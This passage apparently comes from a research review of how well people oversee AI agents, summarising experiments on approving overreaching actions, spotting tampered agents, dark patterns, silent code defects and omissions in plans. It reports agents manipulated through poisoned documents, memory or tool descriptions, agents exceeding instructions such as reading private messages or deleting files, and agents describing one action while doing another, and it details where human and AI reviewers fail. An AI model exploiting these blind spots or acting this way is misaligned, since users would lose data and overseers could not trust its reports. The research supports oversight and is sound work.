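Ten of the 35 people chose "never" for private information, two chose automatic access, and the other 23 saw a prompt asking for approval. Seventeen of those 23 (74%) approved the request. Including the two who chose automatic access, the assistant read the private messages of 19 of the 35 people (54%), compared with 35% in the approve-everything group.

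Applying the same correction to all seven actions gives 148 of 245 (60.4%) against 96 of 238 (40.3%). This shrinks the gap from about 26 percentage points to 20, so the missing refusals account for only about a quarter of the original gap. Yan's adjusted estimate of the difference is also 20 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The own-rules group also blocked less overreach than the model-first group, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

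Yan's experiment can't identify what explains the rest. Hurry seems an unlikely cause, because people with their own rules spent about 9.0 seconds on each prompt, compared with 7.9 in the approve-everything group, although the second average includes more easy requests. Perhaps people felt they had already dealt with the risk by writing rules, or took a prompt as a sign that the rules were working. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did, so that feeling didn't alert them to the problem.

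The groups may also have contained different kinds of people. After the first 100 submissions, Yan recruited 21 more people for the own-rules design alone, so 19 of its 35 participants were not randomly assigned. Among the original participants the gap was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. If participants were equally likely to be assigned to each design, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 500 tries. More people may have given up on the design that asked them to write rules first, and those who stayed could have been unusually patient or agreeable.

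Yan, the study's only author, had no access to an ethics review board, so the study had no formal ethics review. Participants gave informed consent, and the assistant never touched a real account. Yan also describes no independent check on which of the 18 actions counted as overreach, and this matters more for the results than the missing ethics review.

### Is an approval a miss or a preference?

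The airport call counted as overreach because none of the day's tasks asked for it, yet 30 of the 34 people who made every approval decision themselves allowed it. Those 30 approvals make up almost a third of that group's apparent failures.

These approvals are arguably failures, because the participants' job was to supervise the assistant and it was acting outside its instructions. A user who approves whatever looks helpful also gives an agent more and more freedom without deciding to. Some approvals contradicted what people had said a few minutes earlier. Before the simulated day, Yan asked everyone about eight examples, such as whether the assistant should read private messages it had not been asked to touch. People in the own-rules group later saw 56 prompts for overreach that matched an example they had answered with "never", and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered once they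 saw the details, or they may have been paying less attention.

On the other hand, the prompts clearly named the action, and a user who says yes to a clear request has extended the task, as an employer does by agreeing to an extra errand that an assistant suggests. The call cost nothing and might have saved a wasted trip. People also approved it four times as often as the public post about travelling, which suggests they were reading the prompts, since people who weren't would have approved both at about the same rate.

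Users also disagree about what an agent should be allowed to do. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises an earlier survey in which 203 people in the US decided what data a future assistant could share with various apps. They agreed unanimously on few requests, and the same person might share their location for one purpose but not another. In that survey, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), 5 of the 20 permission questions had planted flaws in that they included data the task didn't need. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, cite such differences to argue that each user should be able to set their own permissions. If they are right, researchers can't use a single answer key to decide which approvals are mistakes.

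The preference explanation is more convincing for the airport call than for permanently deleting a work timesheet or reading private messages. About a third of the approve-everything group allowed these actions, even though the day's tasks gave no reason for either. The files and money were also imaginary, so a $25 lounge pass may have seemed more attractive than it would in real life. At the end, Yan asked participants whether each action that ran was "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". This would help separate regretted approvals from deliberate ones, but Yan does not report the answers.

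Researchers who measure agents' overreach without human reviewers face the same problem. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as overreach if the request did not authorise it, "explicitly or implicitly", and it changes something or reads sensitive data. The airport call might not count under that definition. The standard in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) is what a reasonable user would expect.

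In one of Lim and Neo's tests, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow, and an AI judge flagged any agent that edited files in reply. A person checked ten cases and disagreed with the judge on three, in which the agent had changed only comments or documents and the person didn't think that mattered. Lim and Neo kept the strict rule because ignoring "minor" edits would change what the test measured. By the person's standard, only about 55% of the cases the judge flagged would have counted, though this estimate is based on just ten cases.

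Experimenters can avoid much of the dispute by stating the limits in the request. If the user of the shared drive says to leave the Contracts folder alone and then approves a plan to delete it, nearly everyone would call that a mistake. Clear limits also make the test easier for agents. In Qu and colleagues' paired tests, one model running in Claude Code overreached in 17.1% of scenarios when the request did not state what the agent was allowed to do, and in none when it did. The test would probably be easier for people too, because they could check an action against a written limit instead of judging what the request implied.

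Users leave some limits unstated, though, and a permission system has to handle those too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that such systems separate what an agent may do from what the user actually asked for. It found that users also care whether an action can be undone. An experiment could record whether each planted action was permitted, whether the user asked for it, and whether it could be undone. This would distinguish an approved airport call from an approved permanent deletion.

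### Do people notice that an agent is deceiving them?

Yan's assistant described its actions accurately, but if an attacker has tampered with an agent, its description of the work may also be wrong. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice. The researchers recruited 303 people through Prolific and gave each person three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, answering email or comparing travel prices. The participants worked with agents built on GPT-4o and did not know the study was about security.

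In every task, the researchers had tampered with something the agent relied on, such as a document, its memory or a tool description. The agent then gave a biased recommendation, reported something false or passed on private information. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable", and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

Each participant also received one of three kinds of warning.

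| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer shown once at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder next to every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

The 8.6% in the paper's abstract applies only to the weakest warning, and the overall figure was 14.1%. Far fewer people understood the manipulation. With the disclaimer, about 2.7% described it correctly.

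These percentages probably refer to tasks rather than people. Li and colleagues also compare the 85 participants (28% of the sample) who noticed an attack with the 218 who did not. Both figures can be right if the 85 include people who noticed a manipulation in only one of three tasks. The group sizes are harder to explain. The method description gives 101, 103 and 99 people for the three warnings, but the results give 183, 60 and 60, and the 14.1% matches only the sizes in the results. If people moved between groups after random assignment, the comparison between warnings is less reliable than it looks.

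Every task in the experiment also included a manipulation, so the false alarm rate can't be measured. This is a particular problem for the interrupting alert, which told people that the output was suspicious. Anyone who repeated this in the questionnaire counted as having noticed. The alert may have improved people's judgment, or it may only have made them more willing to say that something was wrong. People still reported nothing unusual in about three-quarters of cases after an alert had stopped their work.

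Li and colleagues suggest that alerts help most when the output is easy to check. With an alert instead of the disclaimer, the share of people who noticed rose from 6% to 40% for cover letters, but only from 8% to 15% for travel prices. Readers can see a strange spelling in a letter, but they have to look elsewhere to find out that a price is false. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it may rest on few people. If 60 people saw the alert and each did three of the nine tasks, only about 20 did each task, and 15% would be about three people.

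The paper also reports an "expert's paradox", in which people with technical expertise noticed less than others. With the disclaimer, the rates were 6.8% for people with expertise and 9.6% for others, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that expertise did not help much is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

The participants judged an agent's results rather than its plans. The problem may be worse for plans, because an agent often encounters the tampered material only after it has started work. For example, a user could approve a sound plan to read the applications and recommend a candidate, and the agent could then encounter the manipulation in one of the applications.

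### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Ordinary websites also try to steer people with tricks called dark patterns, such as boxes already ticked or extras added to a shopping basket. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 imitation websites with one dark pattern each. Their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight. To oversee Operator, they watched a recording and could pause it, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task to show disagreement. Nobody told them that the study was about manipulation.

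Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided 72% of the tricks when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. The rate was higher with oversight in ten tasks, equal in four and lower in two, though each of these per-task rates comes from only 10 to 12 people. Tang and colleagues include the four ties when they write that oversight helped in 14 tasks.

Much of the improvement came from the agent. In earlier runs without a supervisor, Operator had avoided 11 of the tricks by itself, and people overseeing it avoided those 98% of the time on average. It had paused to ask the user about the other five, so they are a better test of the human reviewers.

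| Trick | Avoided alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent box | 46% | 82% |
| Demand for personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |

If the recordings matched the earlier runs, people avoided about 54% of the tricks when the decision was left to them. That is better than the 33% they avoided alone, but far below the overall average.

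In many of these successes, participants skipped the task without noticing the trick. They often did so because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. When asked directly, participants said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone. They also lost nothing by skipping a recording, whereas a real user who stops an agent still has to do the shopping.

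The registration task has the same labelling problem. Some participants created an account because they thought registering was normal, and one pointed out that some websites require an account to post. The researchers scored this as falling for the trick, but a user who doesn't mind having another account might disagree.

Overseeing the agent also narrowed what people looked at. Several participants examined only the product it had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." The screen showed the agent's plan as text next to its actions, and some participants relied on the text alone. A written plan could narrow a reader's attention too, because it usually includes only the option the agent picked. Someone approving a plan to buy a particular item can check that it fits the request, but they can't see that a cheaper one was on the same page.

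## Which kinds of flaw go unseen?

Reviewers can see some flaws just by reading the plan. To see others, they have to compare the plan with the original request or know something that isn't on the screen. For example, they can't tell from a plan to buy a particular product that the shop sells a cheaper one.

In the shared-drive plan, a reader can detect the unsafe action from the text alone. Step 3 copies only the listed files, so deleting whole folders in step 5 would destroy files that have no copy. The reader can also tell that the summaries are needless, because no later step uses them.

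Readers can catch the wrong step and the ignored constraint only by comparing the plan with the request. Listing files *created* more than two years ago looks wrong only to a reader who remembers that the user asked about files nobody had *opened*.

A reviewer needs outside knowledge to notice the missing check on the copies. They would also need it to notice that a plan breaks a company rule, unknown to the agent, that invoices must stay on the shared drive for seven years.

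Which group a flaw falls into can depend on the reader and the interface. An experienced administrator may look for a backup check out of habit, and if the interface hides the request, the reader has to remember the Contracts exclusion.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses AI-drafted legal documents, draws a simpler distinction between invented citations, which a lawyer can look up, and missing precedents, which a lawyer can find only by redoing the research. That may be true of precedents, but a reviewer can find the flaw involving the Contracts folder by checking one line of the request.

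### Errors in plain view

People miss many errors that they could catch from the text alone. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, and even players of the browser game, who were looking for threats, missed 12% of the most obviously destructive ones.

Doctors miss plain errors in written reports as well. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, two trainee radiologists proofread 100 reports containing 64 errors. One caught only 39% of the errors that confused left and right, and the other caught only 28%. The AI model DeepSeek-R1 caught 94% of them, which suggests that the text usually contained enough information to detect the error.

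Missing words are not necessarily harder to find than wrong ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 12 radiologists looked for missing words that could be detected from the rest of the report. They caught 62% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. The gap between 62% and the trainees' results may mean little, because the two studies used different readers and reports, but it does suggest that an omission can be fairly easy to catch if the surrounding text reveals it.

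### Code that looked finished

The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on flaws that people can find only by comparing the agent's work with the request. Each of the 36 participants had two tasks with a silent defect, two in which the agent's first version of the code was correct, and two in which it failed visibly, in an order that varied between participants.

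The agent wrote its code into the participant's file. Participants then had to run hidden checks and could not move on until the code passed. Visibly failing code typically returned nothing, and a comment beside the failed checks pointed to the problem. Code with a silent defect passed the checks, so to find the defect, participants had to compare the code with the task description, which they could reopen at any time, or try an example that exposed it.

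The 28 silent defects they resolved, out of 71, were spread unevenly across the tasks.

| What the code had to do | Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capital letters | Separated "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Queue members by their earliest request | Kept the request listed first, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) |
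| Show each machine's latest status | Kept the reading listed first, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) |

The gap between the refunds and the back-to-back classes is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people per task. Refunds were one of three kinds of amount the code had to handle, so anyone who checked each kind would have reached the faulty one. Back-to-back classes are a special case that a reviewer has to think of, and the defect was a single extra character, "<=" where the code needed "<". By contrast, the defects in the queue and the machine readings were almost the same mistake, and people resolved them at similar rates.

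Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first three tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the last three), so asking users whether they are sure would reveal little about whether they had missed one.

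People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The average was 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But participants gave these ratings at the end of each task, so finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough.

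Successful reviews also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the flaws people found, so five more minutes might not have made the other reviews succeed. Time alone was not enough, since participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the overlapping classes, where one of 12 people succeeded, and 6.1 minutes on the charges, where nine of 12 did.

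People spent 62% of the time without typing in the successful cases, compared with 43% in the unsuccessful ones. They may have been reading or thinking, which keyboard records can't show. Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished caught defects from missed ones.

Catching a flaw seems to have depended more on what people checked than on whether they checked. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in about 92% of cases, both before and after they received feedback halfway through. But after the feedback, they tested something relevant to the task's requirements in 63% of cases, up from 50%, and recognised the defect in 54%, up from 31%. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not include tags with different capitalisation, tried some, and saw the code fail.

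#### Skill and recent failures

More skilled programmers resolved more of their silent defects. The six beginners resolved 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%, a trend that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). Frequent users of AI agents were not noticeably better at catching the agents' mistakes. Skill could matter even more for plans, because a reader can't make up for a gap in knowledge by running the plan.

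Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more alert. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one task with correct code came in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after adjustment for task difficulty. The researchers suggest that the failure prompted closer checking and that a single success undid the effect.

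This would be an important result for agents that are usually right, but the evidence is weak. The 11 cases came from six people. Participants who encountered the silent defect before the visible failure resolved it in 39% of cases. If the visible failure had made people more alert and the effect had then worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%. It fell to 9%, which suggests that chance, or some difference between the groups, contributed.

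The paper reports an overall rate of 40% for silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the two groups add up to only 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%, and the difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant in a simple test (p ≈ 0.14).

The experiment as a whole probably underestimates how hard it is to notice similar flaws in a plan, because participants could run the code and compare the result with the description. But a plan is much shorter than a program and can be read without knowing Python, so a dropped Contracts exclusion may be easier to spot than an extra "=".

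### Are omissions harder to see?

The little evidence on people doesn't clearly show that they miss omissions more often than wrong statements, though one would expect this because an omission gives the reader no particular line to question.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment in which 20 physicians answered 18 patient messages by editing AI-written drafts. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. On average, physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

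According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. The PcMED figures also allow only a small difference between the two. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each flawed draft, and the average was only slightly above 13, so no draft can have been missed much more often than the others. But the four drafts were about different patients, so differences in medical difficulty could have hidden a real difference between omissions and errors.

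People may find more omissions when they look for them with the source at hand. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared medical documents with AI-written summaries and marked important sentences that the summaries had left out. Fox and colleagues report that the clinicians found about half of the omissions. For some documents, a computer program also flagged possible omissions. It flagged 57% of the true ones, and the clinicians found another 22%.

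AI reviewers have much more trouble with omissions than with other errors. Fox and colleagues made flawed versions of clinical notes, each with a single fact removed, added or altered. They then asked AI models to score each flawed note and its original against a transcript of the consultation. Across eight reviewer setups, the flawed note got the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one was missing (guessing would give 50%).

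*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well AI models detect wrong additions and missing answers in the same material. The models reviewed 240 lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions. The researchers had added two wrong answers to one version of each list and removed two right ones from another. The two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong additions but only 10% and 15% of the missing answers. The largest model found 38% of the missing answers, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions for every list that was already correct.

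These results matter for plans because some products use a second AI model to review an agent's work. A model that reliably blocks dangerous commands might still fail to flag a plan that omits a backup check.

Fox and colleagues detected more omissions when they had the AI list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note, rather than asking it whether anything was missing. One version detected 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound notes. Another detected 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Similarly, a reviewer of the shared-drive plan could list the user's requirements and look for the step that meets each one. This would expose the dropped Contracts exclusion, but it would expose the missing check only if the reviewer thought to include checking in the list.

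Some omissions leave a misleading trace. In a smaller test, the first of these methods detected 34% of omissions when the fact was completely absent and 17% when a fragment of it remained. It detected none of 33 when the fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. Similarly, if a plan lacked step 4 but step 6 gave the location of the "verified copies", a reader might assume that the agent had verified them. Fox and colleagues found no published figures on how often people miss omissions of this kind.

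### When the reviewer sees only results

The hardest flaws to see are those that people can spot only with knowledge that isn't on the screen. Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, planted such flaws in a written specification. Their agents built computer simulations of a device that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, using a detailed guide that contained the equations, the values and a five-stage plan for building the simulation.

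The researchers planted one physics error in each of four copies of the guide and used an unaltered copy as a control. They told the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, to follow the guide exactly and record any discrepancy it noticed. They did not tell it that the guide might contain an error. After each stage the agent stopped, and a person looked at plots of the results, but not the code, and decided whether it could continue.

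| Planted error | Effect on the simulation | Did the agent flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign in an equation | The calculation failed | Yes |
| Wrong units in a formula | Some values were 30 times too high | Yes |
| Term missing from a conservation law | The equations became unsolvable | Only after a human hint |
| Missing correction for porous material | Every stage ran, and the final curve matched real measurements | Never |

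Castro and colleagues conclude that the agent caught errors when they conflicted with something else in the guide. For example, the reversed sign disagreed with an equation elsewhere, whereas nothing in the guide conflicted with the missing correction. But the result could also depend on whether the error was a wrong statement or an omission. Without help, the agent flagged both wrong statements and neither omission, as the research on AI reviewers would suggest. Four errors, each tested in a single build, are too few to tell these explanations apart.

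A contradiction did not always reveal a flaw, either. An early draft of the guide accidentally contained two versions of the formula for porous material, one with the correction and one without. Their values differed by a factor of 3.5, but none of the agents mentioned the conflict.

In the two cases where the calculation broke down, the person approving the stages could have seen that something was wrong, but the plots might not have shown where the error was. Looking at plots still had some use, since people noticed stray points on a curve that the agents had accepted in two builds during the guide's development.

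The missing correction was much harder to spot. Before the final stage, the agent adjusted several values to make the simulation match laboratory measurements, which largely cancelled out the error. The finished curve looked right even though one of the adjusted values was 41% lower than in every other build. The only warning sign was a voltage drop at the bottom of the guide's normal range, and the agent explained it away. A reviewer might have questioned the drop, but had little reason to because it was still within that range.

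To find the error, the reviewer would have needed something to compare the results with, such as an independently built simulation. The researchers had discovered the original conflict over porous material this way, when two builds gave different results and an agent told to compare them traced the difference to the formulas.

The experiment counted only what the agent flagged, so it doesn't measure how often people catch flaws. The guide was also far more technical than most plans, and it contained instructions for the agent, whereas a plan contains the agent's own proposals. But approving an agent's work by its results has the same weakness in simpler tasks. In the shared-drive plan, the agent's closing message to the team could be identical whether or not all the copies were readable.

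Sometimes the plan is sound but the agent doesn't follow it. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common error was that the agent described one action and carried out another. Some participants overlooked the first wrong step because the agent carried on and they expected it to correct itself. The currency plan was a related case because readers had to remember that the agent would take only one action per main step.

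Asking people which failures they would notice can't replace planting failures and seeing which ones they catch. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who had experienced a type of failure rated it as more noticeable than did people who only thought it could happen. The first group may have learned what to look for. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so anyone who had missed one would count as never having experienced it.

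### Obvious and disguised flaws compared

The next table compares flaws that should be easier to see with flaws that should be harder. A contrast counts as controlled if reviewers judged the same material and only the kind of flaw changed.

| Reviewers and material | Easier to see | Harder to see | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, commands in a game | Obvious destruction: 88% blocked | Outside the task: 65% blocked | No, different commands |
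| People, output of tampered agents (with alerts) | Cover letter: 40% noticed | Travel price: 15% noticed | No, different tasks |
| People, agent's code | Visible failure: had to be fixed | Silent defect: 39% resolved | Partly: same tasks, but no comparable rate |
| People, silent defects only | Ignored refunds: 75% resolved | Merged classes: 8% resolved | No, different tasks |
| People, replies to patients | Factual error: about 25–33% caught | Omission: about the same | No, different messages |
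| AI, clinical notes | Added or altered fact: 79–94% of pairs | Missing fact: 50–63% of pairs | Partly: each note had a sound twin, but the facts differed |
| AI, answer lists | Wrong answer added: 71–86% caught | Right answer removed: 10–38% caught | Yes |
| AI, simulation guide | Wrong sign or units: 2 of 2 flagged | Missing term or correction: 0 of 2 unaided | No, one build per error |

Reviewers caught disguised flaws less often in most rows, but the only fully controlled comparison involves AI reviewers and lists of words. For people, the differences could also come from the subject, the wording or how much the reviewers knew. The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues doesn't provide a controlled comparison for people either, because each kind of flaw appeared in a different writing task.

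### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies compared an omission with an equally damaging wrong step in the same agent plan. The shared-drive plan could be used for this comparison. One version would leave out step 4, and the other would keep it but have the agent check only that the number of copies matches the number of originals. In both versions, an unreadable copy would be discovered only after the original was gone, but the second version would give the reader a faulty step to question.

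The dropped exclusion could also be tested in two versions. Step 1 would not mention the Contracts folder in the first version and would say "including the Contracts folder" in the second. The request and the harm are the same in both, so if people caught the second much more often, the cause would have to be the explicit mention of the folder.

Each reviewer should see only one version, because the first would give away the second. Some should see the sound plan instead. A single pair would need about 170 reviewers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 35%. One pair would not be enough, though, because the result might reflect that particular plan more than the effect of omissions.

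A further test could separate people who didn't read carefully from people who didn't know enough. Half of the reviewers would see a note beside the plan saying that copies to this backup disk sometimes fail. The note would have to appear with the sound plan too, to show whether it simply made people object more. If the note greatly increased the number who noticed the missing check, without a similar rise in false alarms, many of those who missed it without the note had probably read the plan but didn't know enough to see the flaw.

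## Does the length or presentation of a plan change what reviewers catch?

No published experiment seems to have lengthened an agent's plan, kept the flaw the same, and counted how many reviewers still noticed it. Researchers have usually kept length constant so that it would not affect their results. Chen and colleagues gave the plans in their robot puzzle similar numbers of steps, and Ghosh and colleagues used six-step plans in their writing experiment, except for the warm-up.

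Evidence about other kinds of long material doesn't settle how a plan's length affects what reviewers catch. Someone reading a long record of an agent's past actions usually has a finished result to compare it with, while someone reviewing a plan does not. Anthropic found a lower blocking rate late in its testers' sessions, but that finding concerns a long series of short approval requests and doesn't show what happens when a single plan grows from 6 steps to 60.

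### What is known about length

Reviewers probably miss more flaws in longer plans. Six practitioners told Felder and colleagues that they skimmed or hurried through plan review. One of them read at most one page before accepting a plan, and said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. The saved coding plans that Abubakar and colleagues collected averaged about two pages. If flaws were equally likely to be anywhere in a plan of that length, a reviewer who stopped after one page would never reach about half of them.

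But shortening a plan can also hide flaws. In the flawed shared-drive plan, a reader can object to the step "delete every folder that contains a listed file". If the agent wrote "remove the old files" but still planned to delete the folders, the reader couldn't see the danger. A fair test of length would therefore add sound steps around the flawed one without rewording it. It would also vary the flaw's position, because step 5 is near the end of a six-step plan but near the start of a 30-step one.

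The closest experiment used answers to reasoning questions instead of plans. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 people, mostly professionals, to judge 15 of GPT-5's answers to questions from a critical-thinking test. Each answer gave a step-by-step analysis and then a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of them, the researchers planted a wrong conclusion and left the analysis intact. They sorted the answers, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length.

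According to the study's statistical model, when answers were short, people caught 25% of the wrong ones and rejected about 29% of the correct ones, so they could not tell the two apart (d' of about −0.1). They did best with medium-length answers, catching 54% of the wrong ones and rejecting about 19% of the correct ones (d' of about 1.0). With long answers, they caught 31% of the wrong ones and rejected about 21% of the correct ones (d' of about 0.3).

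This result is weak evidence that medium length is best. Each answer belonged to a different question, so nobody compared a short and a long version of the same answer. With seven wrong answers spread over three groups, at least one group had no more than two, so a single hard question could have produced much of the pattern. The 95% confidence intervals for medium answers (36% to 71%) and long ones (17% to 49%) also overlap. Even the longest answer was about a sixth as long as the average saved coding plan. Human code review offers closer evidence of how size and order affect people who check technical work.

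### Searching an agent's record for errors

Researchers have paid more attention to long records of completed actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser. It first shows a plan that the user can edit, then adds a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

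In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online cart, collect tuna recipes in a spreadsheet, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 on the aquarium task. In six of those 10, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. As with the trip to Japan, the error arose only when the agent carried out the plan.

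Participants also found the record wordy and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, whether the agent's finished answers were correct. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A "citation" display summarised the work in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

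| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers not accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 1 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 2 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each display was tested with different tasks, so the errors in the specification may have been easier to catch. The gap between 39% and 65% would not be statistically significant even if all the judgments were independent (p ≈ 0.08). On some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct answer.

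Six of the 12 participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One of them wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A sensible plan may therefore make people less likely to find errors in the work that follows it.

The third study tested the specification more carefully, with 12 new participants. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with a redesigned display, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and their tasks. The redesign kept the full record and added lists of requirements and assumptions, with each entry linked to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked requirements the agent had met, a yellow question mark those whose status was unknown, and a red cross those the agent had contradicted.

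| Measure | Ordinary record | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence in wrong answers they accepted (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence in correct answers they accepted (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

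Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report overall accuracy of 73% and 77% and conclude that the redesign made no meaningful difference. The counts in the first two rows, which follow from their published averages, show that people caught the same number of errors with either display. The gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

People who caught an error did so about 41 seconds faster with the redesign, though the confidence interval includes zero. People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the redesign, and this effect is slightly better supported because its interval just excludes zero. With the ordinary record, people were 1.4 points more confident in the correct answers they accepted than in the wrong ones. This difference disappeared with the redesign, so doubt no longer helped to show which answers needed a second look.

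The researchers suggest that the green ticks may be to blame. They filled in the checklist from the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent wrongly reported that it had met it. A product in which the agent grades its own plan would have the same weakness. For example, a tick beside "leaves the Contracts folder alone" would reassure a reader even if step 1 included that folder.

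The errors came from real runs of the agent, not from the experimenters, and everyone reviewed finished work. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. With 24 wrong answers for each display, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

### A diagram that shows every step

The flowchart had the lowest detection rate of the three short displays, but in an experiment with planted errors, a different kind of diagram had the highest. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. Each person saw ten solutions in one of four formats and had to pick the faulty step in any solution they thought was wrong.

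With plain text, people detected 73.5% of the errors and took 64.7 seconds per problem. They detected 80.6% when the text had coloured highlights and appeared one step at a time, 82.5% when the solution looked like a short computer program, and 85.6% when a graph linked each number to the calculation it came from. People using the graph were also the fastest, at 57.9 seconds per problem. None of these formats indicated where the error was.

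The two results about diagrams may be compatible, because the graph showed every calculation, including the wrong one, while the flowchart showed only the agent's main actions. An error inside one of those actions could stay hidden unless the reader opened the right screenshot.

A worked solution is like a plan because one bad step can spoil a sequence that looks sensible. But a reader can check arithmetic from what is on the screen, so the result applies best to flaws that are visible in the plan itself, such as the deletion of whole folders. The new formats also changed several things at once, including the colours, the layout and a summary of the problem. The solutions came from a pool of 450 wrong and 50 correct ones, so the experiment is a poor test of false alarms. All the solutions had four to seven steps because the researchers feared longer ones would overburden people.

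### A structured editor for coding plans

Felder and colleagues redesigned the plan itself because some of the practitioners they interviewed had struggled with hundreds of lines of text in a terminal, or with several numbered lists that each restarted at 1. They built Waypoint, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that separates the parts of a plan most in need of review from the rest.

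- **Assumptions** carry a label that shows what supports them: the project's own files, a named outside source, a test planned for later, or nothing. If the files don't support an assumption, the plan must either link it to a test or state what happens if it is false.
- **Decisions** cover new or unconventional choices, with the agent's reasons and the alternatives it rejected.
- **Acceptance tests** end each phase of the plan. Each is a yes-or-no criterion that the agent can check with a command, or one marked for a person to judge.

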